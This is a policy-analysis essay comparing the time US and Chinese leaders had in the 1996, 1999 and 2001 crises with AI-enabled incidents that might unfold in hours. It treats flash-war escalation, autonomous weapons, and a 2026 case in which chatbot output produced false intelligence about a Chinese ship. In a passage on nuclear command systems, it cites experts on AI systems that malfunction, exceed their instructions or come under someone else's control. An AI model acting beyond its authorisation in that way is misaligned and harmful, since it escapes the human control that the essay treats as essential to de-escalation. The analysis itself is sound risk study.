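# Decision time in US–China crises: 1996, 1999 and 2001 compared with AI incidents that unfold in hours

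## What counts as a crisis and how its time is measured

In April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft collided with a Chinese naval fighter over the South China Sea. The collision took seconds. The fighter crashed, the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days while the two governments argued over the cause, the release of the crew and plane, and whether Washington would apologise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China's air and maritime coercion*, a letter from the US ambassador with two carefully worded expressions of regret gave both sides a way out of the standoff.

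Scholars usually study this crisis alongside two earlier ones. In March 1996, shortly before Taiwan's presidential election, China fired ballistic missiles into waters off two of the island's ports, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier battle groups to the area. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Large anti-American demonstrations followed in China. According to the Chinese scholar Wu (2008), in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, the two governments needed several months to repair relations.

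In an AI-enabled incident, an AI system would carry out a cyberattack, or armed machines would select and fire on targets without a person's approval. Either might last only hours, so it is unclear whether leader-mediated de-escalation, which means ending or limiting a crisis through messages and bargains that national leaders approve, could still work. Some writers argue that it could not, because machines would attack and counterattack faster than any leader could respond. Whether they are right depends partly on which period is being measured, since a crisis contains several and their lengths can differ by a factor of thousands.

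### Limited time as part of the definition

In everyday speech "crisis" covers almost any urgent trouble, and the political scientist Charles Hermann thought scholars were not much more careful with the word. His *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969) defines a crisis as a situation that threatens high-priority goals of the decision-makers, surprises them, and "restricts the amount of time available for response before the decision is transformed".

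That last phrase defines short time relative to a point after which leaders face a different and usually worse choice. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US officials believed that once the Soviet missiles in Cuba were ready to fire, removing them would carry a serious risk that someone would launch a few in retaliation. President Kennedy first met his advisers on a Tuesday and proclaimed the blockade a week later. In Korea in 1950, that point was the North's conquest of the whole peninsula. President Truman held his first meeting on a Sunday evening and committed ground troops early that Friday. Hermann counts both decision times as short, but adds that a detected missile launch would leave even less time.

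Hermann then arranged threat, time and surprise as the three dimensions of a cube and asked how decisions would differ from one corner to another. He hypothesized that a change in time alone makes a large difference. When threat and surprise are high but there is time to spare, officials search widely for ideas and still follow normal procedures to some extent. His example is the fifteen weeks in 1947 that began with Britain's notice that it would stop aiding Greece and ended in the Marshall Plan. When time is short, a few people at the top decide with little information, rely on analogies that only partly fit and on their existing views of the adversary, and tend to do too much or too little. The essay illustrates these hypotheses with cases but does not test them.

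Leaders who expect a threat probably have a plan ready, and Hermann thought that they would then respond almost by reflex, faster than in a true crisis. When China began shelling the islands of Quemoy and Matsu in August 1958, the United States quickly reinforced its Seventh Fleet. The journalist Stewart Alsop wrote that Washington had really made the basic decisions in 1954 and 1955. Hermann thought this overstated, but some of the deciding had been done before the shelling began. A pre-delegated response takes this further, because someone authorises it in advance and a commander or a machine can then carry it out without asking again.

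The other standard definition comes from the International Crisis Behavior project, which has catalogued 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007) defines a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. Unlike the first definition, this one does not require surprise, and it refers to "finite" rather than "restricted" time. A crisis can therefore last for months, as long as leaders believe their time to respond will run out.

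Not every event that people call a crisis carries a danger of war. In *Understanding the Historical Record*, the US scholar Swaine treats the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1995–96 as a full political-military crisis. He calls the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 collision "near crises", which involved a conflict of interest and time pressure but no realistic chance of fighting. He notes that many US officials saw even 1995–96 as something less than a crisis. All three cases involved time pressure and a threat to something important.

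Under the International Crisis Behavior Project's definition, a crisis begins only when a state's highest-level decision-makers believe its conditions are met. If machines strike and strike back before any leader has heard of it, then on a literal reading the exchange happens before the crisis starts. The two capitals may also enter the crisis at different times, or only one may enter it. The project's *Version 16* page cites a study that found 109 "one-sided" crises between 1918 and 1994, in which one state believed itself to be in crisis because of an adversary's act and the adversary did not. If a government's own software broke into a foreign network without the government's knowledge, that government would start out as the unaware adversary.

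### The clocks

An invented border incident shows how to measure all this. Northland and Southland share a river border. At 02:00 an armed Northland patrol drone that picks its own targets opens fire on a Southland border post, and it stops at 02:04. The attack knocks out the post's radio, so Southland's government doesn't learn until 05:00 what happened and that the drone was probably Northland's. Southland's army has orders to shell the drone's base at 08:00 unless the government calls it off. At 05:00 Southland's foreign minister phones Northland but reaches a duty officer who has no authority to say anything. At 07:00 Northland's national security adviser calls back on the president's behalf, and Southland postpones the shelling. Thirty-five days after the attack, the two governments publish a joint statement, Northland pays compensation, and both accept that the matter is over.

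| Term | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Event time | How long the harmful act itself lasts, from first to last effect | 4 minutes |
| Recognition time (R) | From the start of the event until a government knows what happened and who is probably responsible | 3 hours |
| Response window (W) | From the start of the event until the next step by either side makes matters much harder to reverse | 6 hours |
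| Decision time (D) | What recognition leaves of the response window: D = W − R | 3 hours |
| Contact time (C) | From the first attempt to reach the other government until an exchange with someone who can speak for its leadership | 2 hours |
| Settlement time | From the start of the event until both governments accept an end to the crisis | 35 days |

Contact came in time because C was two hours and D was three. Event time made no difference, because the army's order set the deadline. Southland would have had until 08:00 whether the drone fired for one second or for half an hour.

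If Southland had instead given an automated battery standing permission to destroy the drone's base ten minutes after any attack, W would fall to 10 minutes while R stayed at 180, so D would be minus 170 minutes. A negative decision time means that the next step comes before the government knows there is anything to decide. Here it would come nearly three hours before, and no telephone line would help.

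Comparing C with D assumes that a government waits until it understands an event before it calls, but it could call earlier. Southland's minister could have called at 02:30 to ask what was happening, knowing only that a border post had gone silent. If *s* is the time from the start of the event to the first call, contact comes early enough whenever *s* + C is less than W. Comparing C with D covers the case where *s* equals R. An early call might also shorten recognition, since Northland may know whose drone it was. But each government has its own recognition time, and Northland's might learn about the attack from the caller.

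Contact time can be long even when both sides have embassies and telephones. On the fourth day of the 2001 crisis, senior officials in Washington were still struggling to communicate with their Chinese counterparts, according to The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II*, an oral history.

The response window is the hardest of these quantities to pin down. It is partly a matter of choice, because Southland both set the 08:00 deadline and moved it. Swaine, drawing on the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, lists eight principles of crisis management, two of which advise, in effect, keeping the window open. One is to escalate slowly, because each side needs time to read the other's signals, and decisions become crude when the gap between moves is extremely short. Swaine says this is very hard to do if a participant wants to show resolve by seizing the initiative. The other is to leave some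 provocations unanswered, which he says is very hard if leaders readily accept risks or feel bound by their public threats.

Decision time is also hard to measure because leaders act on the time they think they have, which may differ from the deadline historians can often identify afterwards. Hermann reports some evidence that the Korean decision felt even more rushed, compared with the Cuban one, than the difference in their actual length would suggest.

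The encyclopedia entry *Crisis Management* (2014) explains that researchers often break a crisis into "occasions for decision", moments when those in authority have to choose. Each new step creates another. The eleven days of 2001 are how long it took to settle that crisis, and they do not by themselves show how long Washington or Beijing had at any single moment before a further step would have made things worse.

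### Kinds of escalation, and where the human stands

The "next step" that closes a window is usually an escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a monograph by Forrest Morgan and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. A government can therefore escalate without noticing if only the other side considers the threshold significant.

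Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, applies the last two categories to US and Chinese weapons that choose their own targets. Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody intended, and inadvertent escalation from an intended act whose effect on the other side the actor did not foresee. In the border incident, the escalation would be accidental if a software fault made the drone fire. It would be inadvertent if Northland meant the drone to fire warning shots into the water and thought this routine, but Southland took them for the start of an attack. It would be deliberate if Northland ordered the attack on the post to intensify the conflict.

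In each case, Southland's government sees much the same thing, a Northland drone firing at its border post. Recognition time, as defined above, ends when a government knows what happened and who is probably responsible, even if it does not yet know why. Learning why may require contact with the other government, and the answer matters because it is far easier to accept an apology for a software fault than for an order to fire.

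The 1996 crisis carried a risk of inadvertent escalation. The US defence secretary, William Perry, first proposed sending the carriers through the Taiwan Strait, and his military commanders objected. Wu thinks that if the carriers had entered the Strait, China would very likely have taken extra steps to show it was not intimidated, even though both governments meant only to send political signals.

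How quickly one machine reacts to another's error depends on what role people play in the process. The usual terms for these roles come from US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. With a human "in the loop", a weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to the chosen target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon needs no further intervention once someone has activated it.

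When a person is "in" the loop, nothing happens until that person acts, so a slow person slows the exchange down, whereas a slow person "on" the loop merely fails to stop it. At machine speed, automated systems act and react faster than a person can follow and intervene, so the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop largely disappears. The directive sets something like a limit on event time. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or check with the operator.

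These categories are an imperfect guide to AI-enabled incidents. The directive does not apply to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, so it leaves out one of the two kinds of incident. It binds only the US military, and governments have no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, goes further and says that no one can agree on what the term means. In November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on such weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

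An armed machine that picks its own targets does not necessarily use the kind of AI model behind chatbots. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), as of April 2026 the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any autonomous weapon that contained a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems.

### Contact and settlement

Whether leaders could still de-escalate an incident that unfolds in hours depends partly on whether they can make contact before the next step or, in the terms above, whether s + C is less than W. Answering this largely means measuring how fast attacks run, how long governments take to notice them, how long it takes to get someone with authority on the line, and how much each side has authorised its commanders and machines to do in the meantime.

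Swaine's account of crisis management suggests that leaders need not settle a dispute before the next step. He defines crisis management as defusing the crisis and lowering the risk of escalation, not resolving the issue that caused it. Northland and Southland could take 35 days to settle because a conversation at 07:00 had stopped the shelling. If that is the right model, the eleven days of 2001 don't show how much time leaders would need in a faster incident. They would need only enough of an exchange to get both sides to pause, and could negotiate the wording of regrets afterwards.

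That assumes leaders can wait before they have obtained anything. Wu found that both governments faced domestic political pressure during the three crises, and that both tended to press for concessions, which made matters worse. He also found that Washington puts great weight on direct communication, while Beijing cares more about sovereignty, national dignity and symbolic gestures. If a leader could not be seen to wait without first getting an apology, an explanation or a detained crew back, the two sides would have to reach part of the settlement within the response window, and a few hours would probably be too short for that.

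## The argument that AI leaves leaders no time, and the replies to it

Winning a pause takes less time than settling a dispute, but some writers doubt that leaders in an AI incident would have time even for that. Pieced together from several of them, the argument runs:

1. Washington and Beijing settled their past crises because their leaders had days or weeks to use.
2. Incidents involving AI will escalate in hours or less.
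3. Leaders cannot make contact with each other that fast.
4. So leader-mediated de-escalation will not be available.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, gave the best-known version of the argument about speed. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he warned of a "flash war", by analogy with stock-market flash crashes like that of 2010, when trading algorithms helped to drive prices down within minutes. Regulators can suspend trading in a share if its price moves too fast, but Scharre argued that nobody can suspend a battle in the same way. Klare (2018), reviewing Scharre's book *Army of None*, describes its subject more broadly as the consequences of letting machines choose and destroy targets without direct human guidance. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre posed flash war as a question, asking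 whether machines could interact so quickly that they escalate in ways people struggle to control.

Scharre noted that Chinese military academics had speculated about a coming "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat outpaces human decision-making. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, had already published a report titled *Battlefield Singularity* in 2017. A military that expects to reach that point first might welcome it, but Chinese officials have also voiced fears. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, China's disarmament ambassador told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risks of miscalculation and escalation.

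Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how a flash war might start. In a severe political crisis, two militaries have sent swarms of armed drones into the same area. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and if it waits it may lose the swarm. If sunlight looks like a rocket's flame, or a drone malfunctions, one swarm might evade or shoot, and the other side's software would then react. Neither military could have tested the encounter beforehand.

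Altmann and Sauer contrast this with the Cold War, when both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack. People had time to check them, because a bomber or cruise missile needs hours to arrive and a ballistic missile 10 to 30 minutes. After the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow and Washington also had a hotline. Altmann and Sauer think that militaries competing for speed will give up this time to check.

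One of their civilian examples is weaker than it looks. In 2011 the pricing algorithms of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. This illustrates a runaway process well, but the price took weeks to climb, one of the sellers eventually stepped in, and nobody bought the book.

Johnson's *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* presents two fictional scenarios in which AI-enabled weapons turn a low-level conflict between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait into a nuclear exchange that neither side meant to start. The paradox in the title is that two countries may feel free to fight small wars because each can destroy the other. The scenarios can show that such escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

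The argument depends on the causal claim in its premise about past crises. Officials took eleven days in 2001, but they may not have needed that long. In the Cold War false alarms that Altmann and Sauer cite, human judgment led to restraint without any bargain between leaders, sometimes within the flight time of a missile. So a dangerous moment can pass in minutes, even if leaders can't bargain that fast.

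### The condition for making contact in time

If a government waits until it understands an event before it calls the other side, contact comes in time when

C ≤ W − R

The premises about speed and contact support the conclusion only if this condition fails.

Suppose, with invented figures, that software from one country cripples a port in the other at midnight. The victim's standing orders call for retaliation after six hours, so W is 6. Its officials need four hours to work out what happened and who is probably responsible, so R is 4 and D is 2. If they then need 12 hours to reach someone who can speak for the other country's leadership, they get through at 16:00, ten hours after their forces have retaliated.

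Suppose the only change is that the standing orders hold retaliation for 24 hours. The attack runs just as fast, R is still 4 and C is still 12, but D is now 20, so the two governments are talking eight hours before the deadline.

| Illustrative case | W | R | D = W − R | C | Does contact come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation after 6 hours | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | No, 10 hours late |
| Standing orders hold retaliation for 24 hours | 24 | 4 | 20 | 12 | Yes, with 8 hours to spare |
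| Retaliation after 6 hours, instant recognition | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 | No, 6 hours late |
| Retaliation after 6 hours, contact in 1 hour | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Yes, with 1 hour to spare |

If the other government takes half a day to answer, it is not enough to know immediately who did it, or to call at midnight before anyone knows anything. With these figures for R and C, the window has to stay open for at least 16 hours.

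So W is partly a political choice, which a government can make before any incident happens. But the window closes at the next serious step by either side, so a victim that waits 24 hours to respond gets all 24 only if the other side, or the other side's software, doesn't strike again in the meantime. Waiting also has drawbacks if the attack is still doing damage or the government wants to show resolve.

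### How fast would an AI incident escalate?

Much of a war still moves at physical speed. Software may choose a target in an instant, but ships have to sail to the fighting, and the flight times that gave Cold War officials time to decide depend on distance and engines. On this view, a flash war would be only a skirmish at first, because the machines could use only the forces already within range, and a wider war would have to wait for reinforcements.

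Altmann and Sauer's scenario partly answers this objection, since both swarms are already in place and close together. Forces gather in a crisis, which is when software might misread a glint of sunlight. But the objection still partly holds. A local clash could sink a ship and kill its crew within minutes and still leave the two governments a day or a week before the next big step, unless missiles are in range and someone has already given permission to fire them. The 2001 collision took seconds, and it did not lead to a second one.

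Cyberattacks have no such distances to cross, so the objection in their case is that they take time to prepare. Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that speed, intensity and control conflict in cyber operations, so an attacker who gains on one tends to lose on the others. An operation that does serious damage and stays under control therefore usually takes a long time to prepare, while a hurried one tends to do little damage or behave unpredictably.

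However, R and W are both measured from the start of the event, after the attacker has prepared. An intruder who has spent a year getting into a power grid may need only minutes to switch it off. Long preparation makes sudden, severe attacks rarer and gives defenders more chances to catch them early, but it doesn't lengthen the response window once an attack has begun. If Maschmeyer's trade-off also holds for operations run by AI, very fast ones should escape their makers' control more often, which would mean fewer devastating attacks but perhaps more accidental ones.

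States have also tended to respond mildly to cyberattacks, and *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, 2023) argues that cyber operations are poor tools for escalating a conflict. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the next machine-speed break-in will lead to war. If governments usually respond late, quietly or not at all, W is often weeks, and contact time hardly matters.

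How far this record applies to AI depends on why the responses were mild. If the attacks did too little damage to be worth a fight, the same should hold when AI carries them out. But if officials thought the matter over and decided to let it go, automation could remove that deliberation. The Straits Times reported a similar worry from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other side could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understands what happened. Erica Lonergan herself is less optimistic about nuclear weapons. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), she wrote that building AI into early warning and nuclear command creates new uncertainty and may make escalation more likely, even if people keep control of the weapons.

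Another reply is that neither country has to rush to use nuclear weapons if each could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate (what strategists call a secure second strike), because neither could be disarmed in the first hour. Altmann and Sauer think autonomous weapons could erode confidence in that ability, because swarms could attack missile launchers, antennas and command systems, and new unmanned systems might threaten the submarines that carry ballistic missiles. They concede that an attacker might have little faith in such a strike, but think the possibility alone would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. Even a secure second strike removes only the pressure to hurry with nuclear weapons, so a captain who thinks his ship is about to be hit still has to decide just as quickly. Under Johnson's paradox, confidence at the nuclear level may also tempt governments to take more risks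 below it.

These replies all leave open whether governments would let machines shoot back. An exchange runs at machine speed only if both sides have authorized machines in advance to respond, and requiring human approval on either side would slow it down. Altmann and Sauer accept a version of this point, saying that their escalation mechanism would not operate against an adversary that has no autonomous weapons.

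Militaries have their own reasons not to delegate decisions to machines. Altmann and Sauer mention the danger that fast autonomous weapons would kill their own side's troops before anyone could intervene, which encourages commanders to keep people involved. But militaries also fear being slower than their opponents. In March 2016 Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate only in things faster than human reaction time, such as cyber and electronic warfare, but might have to reconsider if a competitor proved "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". Governments can therefore choose how much time to leave for human decisions, but each has to guess what the other has chosen. The guess that seems safest in battle is that the other side has delegated, and acting on it shortens the time. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons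 does not cover cyberspace, where Work already allowed for delegation.

### Would AI help governments understand events sooner?

AI might also give leaders time. If it can sort through sensor data, intercepted messages and network logs faster than analysts can, recognition time (R) falls and decision time (D) rises by the same amount. If retaliation is six hours away, cutting recognition from four hours to one would raise decision time from two hours to five. That would be enough for a government that can make contact in four hours, but not for one that needs twelve.

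The objection's arithmetic is correct, but recognition time ends only when a government *knows* what happened, so a confident wrong answer doesn't end it. An episode from the spring of 2026 is an example. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN reported on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, that US forces in the Middle East had prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel because intelligence indicated that it carried components related to nuclear weapons.

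The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report, which circulated widely in the military. Service members were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found that the report was false. One source said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon declined to discuss specific intelligence reports.

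If the account is right, AI produced a false answer early, and the true recognition time lasted until somebody checked that answer. Meanwhile, the answer had brought the next step closer, because nobody would have been preparing to board without it.

The episode is also relevant to the complaint that people who warn about AI and war seldom offer a concrete scenario in which an AI error leads to one. The complaint has some merit. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* divides an "AI-powered military crisis" into initiation, action, effect and response, which is a useful outline but not a concrete scenario. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes three routes to escalation. Operations that use AI, or interfere with the other side's AI, could cause unforeseen failures and so accidental escalation. Unreliable systems could give leaders bad information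 and lead to inadvertent escalation. A government that discovered someone had compromised its AI might escalate deliberately if it thought war was close. Johnson's scenarios are far more concrete, but they are fictional.

The Chinese ship is a real case of the route through bad information that CSET describes. One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war", according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. That is one person's judgment, and boarding a ship need not have led to fighting. People asked the question, passed on the answer, launched the aircraft and finally caught the mistake, all without calling Beijing, so nothing in the story happened at machine speed. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as separate ways in which AI could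 raise the risk that people decide to go to war. The ship is evidence for miscalculation, but it is very little evidence about flash war.

### How fast could leaders make contact?

The best support for the premise about contact comes from Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. She wrote in January 2026, as The Straits Times reported, that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". She also cited the rigid hierarchy that keeps low-ranking Chinese officers from taking the initiative with US counterparts, and Beijing's refusal to answer US calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023.

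If Freeman is right, C depends mainly on politics, and better equipment would do little to shorten it. C would also be longer than any figure in the worked example. With R at 4 hours and C at three days, W would have to be 76 hours. Beijing might be silent because its leaders were still finding out what their own software had done, rather than out of hostility, but Washington would have no way to tell.

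The most promising reply is that two governments can agree in advance to hold their responses for a fixed time after a serious AI incident, whatever they suspect about who is responsible. This would lengthen W without requiring them to shorten R or C. Jiang's proposed hotline would work similarly by letting one government tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A government can say that it doesn't yet know what happened more easily than it can explain the incident, and long before recognition time ends.

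Pre-delegation could also shorten contact time. Leaders who authorise a battery to fire without further approval could give a duty officer the same authority to say "we are holding, and we ask you to hold". Contact would then take only as long as that officer needs to pick up the telephone. Freeman's description of the Chinese hierarchy suggests that Beijing would find this hard to do, and an American president might dislike it too.

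A promise to pause also has to hold when the victim suspects the attack was deliberate. A side that attacked on purpose would have every reason to call the attack an accident and ask for 24 hours. Lonergan notes that the channels Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 come with no means of enforcement or verification, so a victim would have to judge the request by what else it could see, such as whether the attacks had stopped and whether the other side's ships were staying where they were. A pause is much easier to accept if the incident is already over, which may often be true of incidents that last only minutes. In that one respect, a very fast incident could be easier to contain than a slow one, provided that nobody has an automatic reply waiting.

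### A fast attack on nuclear command systems

Most of these replies are weaker when a cyber incident reaches nuclear command systems. US and Chinese experts whose work The Straits Times described warned that an AI system interfering with such a network could leave Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, pointed out that the system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or come under someone else's control, and that the affected country might struggle to tell whether the interference was accidental or ordered.

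If the window is 30 minutes, an illustrative figure from the upper end of the missile flight times that Altmann and Sauer give, and recognition still takes four hours, decision time is minus three and a half hours. Contact after recognition would come too late. An earlier call might just work, since officials who dial at minute 10 and reach someone with authority at minute 15 have 15 minutes left. But the person who answers may be hearing of the incident for the first time.

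In the Cold War, though, those 30 minutes came from the warheads that might be in flight. An intrusion into a computer network carries no warhead, so the victim faces a deadline of minutes only if it believes that missiles are coming too, or that it is about to lose the ability to give orders to its own forces. Officials can check whether missiles are coming. On 9 November 1979 a recorded missile-attack scenario went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and air-defence aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status.

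The 1979 false alarm was an easy test because nobody was trying to defeat the checks, and the Americans needed to learn only that no attack was under way, not who had caused the alarm. A hostile or runaway AI system inside the network might corrupt both the warning and the checks. The Eurasia Review article raises a related danger, that an officer might mistake several AI-written reports based on one invented event for independent confirmation. The 1979 case is therefore reassuring only if some sensors and people remain outside the affected network.

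Leaders' fear of losing contact with their forces is harder to answer. A secure second strike lets a government wait only if its orders can still get through, and an attack on command systems puts that in doubt. CSET's third route matters most here. A government that found an intruder in its command network in a quiet month would probably investigate, but if it found the same intruder while fleets were gathering around Taiwan, it might deliberately escalate while it could still command its forces.

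A person would almost certainly make that decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand a launch decision to a machine. But human control would not give leaders more time. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs reports that Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton University, thinks "military planners may face stronger incentives to rely on AI" when time is extremely short. The leader would still decide, but perhaps after reading a summary written by AI.

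The pessimists are probably right that leaders could not negotiate an end to an incident within 30 minutes, but leaders can act beforehand. Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. This would make such an incident less likely, but it would not help once one had begun, and neither government could easily check that the other was complying. Each government can also decide alone how its forces should behave when they lose contact for no known reason. If their orders are to wait, the deadline depends on how long those forces can hold out by themselves, which may be weeks for a submarine at sea, rather than on a missile's flight time.

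## The 1996 and 1999 crises: how long it took to make contact

Washington and Beijing made contact far faster in 1996 than in 1999. In March 1996, a senior Chinese official had dinner with the US defence secretary within hours of China's first missile launches off Taiwan. In May 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the two presidents took about six and a half days to speak, although they had agreed on a hotline less than two years earlier. The same two governments had better equipment in 1999, so the delay had another cause.

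Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter and 12 in summer, so accounts of these crises sometimes differ by a day.

### Missile tests off Taiwan, March 1996

The 1996 crisis began in May 1995, when President Clinton let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his old university, Cornell, although the administration had assured Beijing that it would refuse him a visa, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Reflections on 25 Years Ago* (2021). China recalled its ambassador and held three rounds of military exercises between July and November. In *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*, the American political scientist Ross (2000) used two main kinds of evidence to reconstruct what followed: interviews with officials, including Robert Suettinger, who directed Asian affairs at the National Security Council, and the published account of William Perry, the defence secretary at the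 time.

On 4 March 1996 Beijing announced that it would test surface-to-surface missiles from 8 to 18 March in waters just off Taiwan's two largest port cities. One target area was about twenty miles from the port of Keelung. Taiwan was to hold its first democratic presidential election on 23 March, and Beijing wanted to weaken support for independence there and warn Washington against encouraging it.

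Ross dates the first three launches to 7 March, a day before the announced period. The time difference probably explains this, since 8 March began in Beijing at 11 a.m. on 7 March in Washington. That evening Liu Huaqiu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, dined in Washington with Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser. The two governments had arranged Liu's visit before the launches, and Perry and Secretary of State Warren Christopher joined the meal to strengthen the American message. Perry called the tests "reckless" and "aggressive" and said China would be making a serious mistake if it continued them.

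Lake and Liu then talked all day on 8 March. According to Wu, who cites China's ambassador at the time, Lake described American policy towards China in full, including a plan to improve relations. Liu and other Chinese diplomats assured the Americans that China did not intend to attack Taiwan.

None of this stopped the exercises. On 9 March Beijing announced live-fire air and naval exercises. On 10 March Perry, Lake, Christopher, the director of central intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff met and agreed to send two carrier battle groups. China fired a fourth missile on 13 March, and on 15 March it announced a last round of exercises near Pingtan, an island within ten nautical miles of Taiwanese-held islands. Lee won the election on 23 March. The period Beijing had set for the exercises ended two days later.

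| Date of China's announcement | What China announced | Planned dates | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 1995 | Missile tests, naval and air exercises | 21–28 July | 3 days |
| 4 March 1996 | Missile tests off two ports | 8–18 March | 4 days |
| 9 March 1996 | Air and naval exercises with live ammunition | 12–20 March | 3 days |
| 15 March 1996 | Joint exercises near Pingtan | 18–25 March | 3 days |

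### How each side read the other's moves

Because of these announcements, recognition time was close to zero. By the time of the launches, American officials had known for days who would fire the missiles, roughly where they would land and when the tests would end. They also knew the earliest date of China's next move, so they knew how long they had to decide on theirs. If China had fired without notice, they would have had only the few minutes of the missiles' flight to judge whether this was a test or the start of an attack on Taiwan's ports.

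The American reply was just as easy to follow. Perry ordered the carrier *Independence* from Okinawa to the waters east of Taiwan and the *Nimitz* from the Persian Gulf to the Philippine Sea. The *Nimitz* had orders to sail at a deliberate pace and never came close to Taiwan. Chinese analysts told Ross that Beijing's leaders had noticed its slow pace. The voyage took many days, which gave Beijing time to ask what the carrier was for. A senior Chinese officer told Wu in 2006 that Washington had also assured Beijing that the carriers would stay out of the Taiwan Strait.

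By the end of February, China had moved more than 100,000 troops into Fujian, the province facing Taiwan. American intelligence agencies agreed that China was putting on a show of force rather than preparing to invade, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research centre at the US National Defense University. Perry thought that China lacked the means to invade and said publicly that attacking would be "a dumb thing" to do. When rumours spread that China might seize one of the small islands under Taiwan's control, Chinese officials privately told the Americans that the exercises would stay around Pingtan.

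The two governments had misread each other for most of the previous year, so time alone had not produced this understanding. Ross found that American officials kept quiet about the 1995 exercises partly because they felt that Beijing, as the offended party, needed to vent its anger, and partly because they wanted Taiwan to learn that provoking China had consequences. Chinese leaders took this silence to mean that Washington had not grasped how serious their threats were, and decided that the next round should be more provocative. Even a ship's detour could cause confusion. In December 1995 the *Nimitz* passed through the Taiwan Strait to avoid bad weather, without any publicity, and in late January Taiwan revealed the passage to the press as if it had been a gesture of support.

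Months of slow signalling in 1995 helped cause the crisis. In March 1996, unlike in 1995, both governments said what they would do and where they would stop, so a few days of notice and direct talk helped contain it.

The three days between the first launches and the carrier order also gave American officials time to argue, and Perry gave up his plan to send the carriers through the Strait. Ross writes that officials at the State Department and the National Security Council wanted a less provocative course, and that General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted the ships farther from China's coastal weapons. That discussion might have taken only an hour, but it had to happen before the ships sailed. Under a standing order to answer any launch by sending carriers through the Strait, it would not have happened.

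### What contact achieved in 1996

The time from the first launch to the dinner, *s* + C, was probably less than twelve hours. The United States was lucky that Liu was in Washington and could dine with three of Clinton's most senior advisers, though perhaps not very lucky, since American and Chinese diplomats had already argued about the tests repeatedly before the launches. The presidents had no hotline to use, because the two countries didn't agree on one until 1997.

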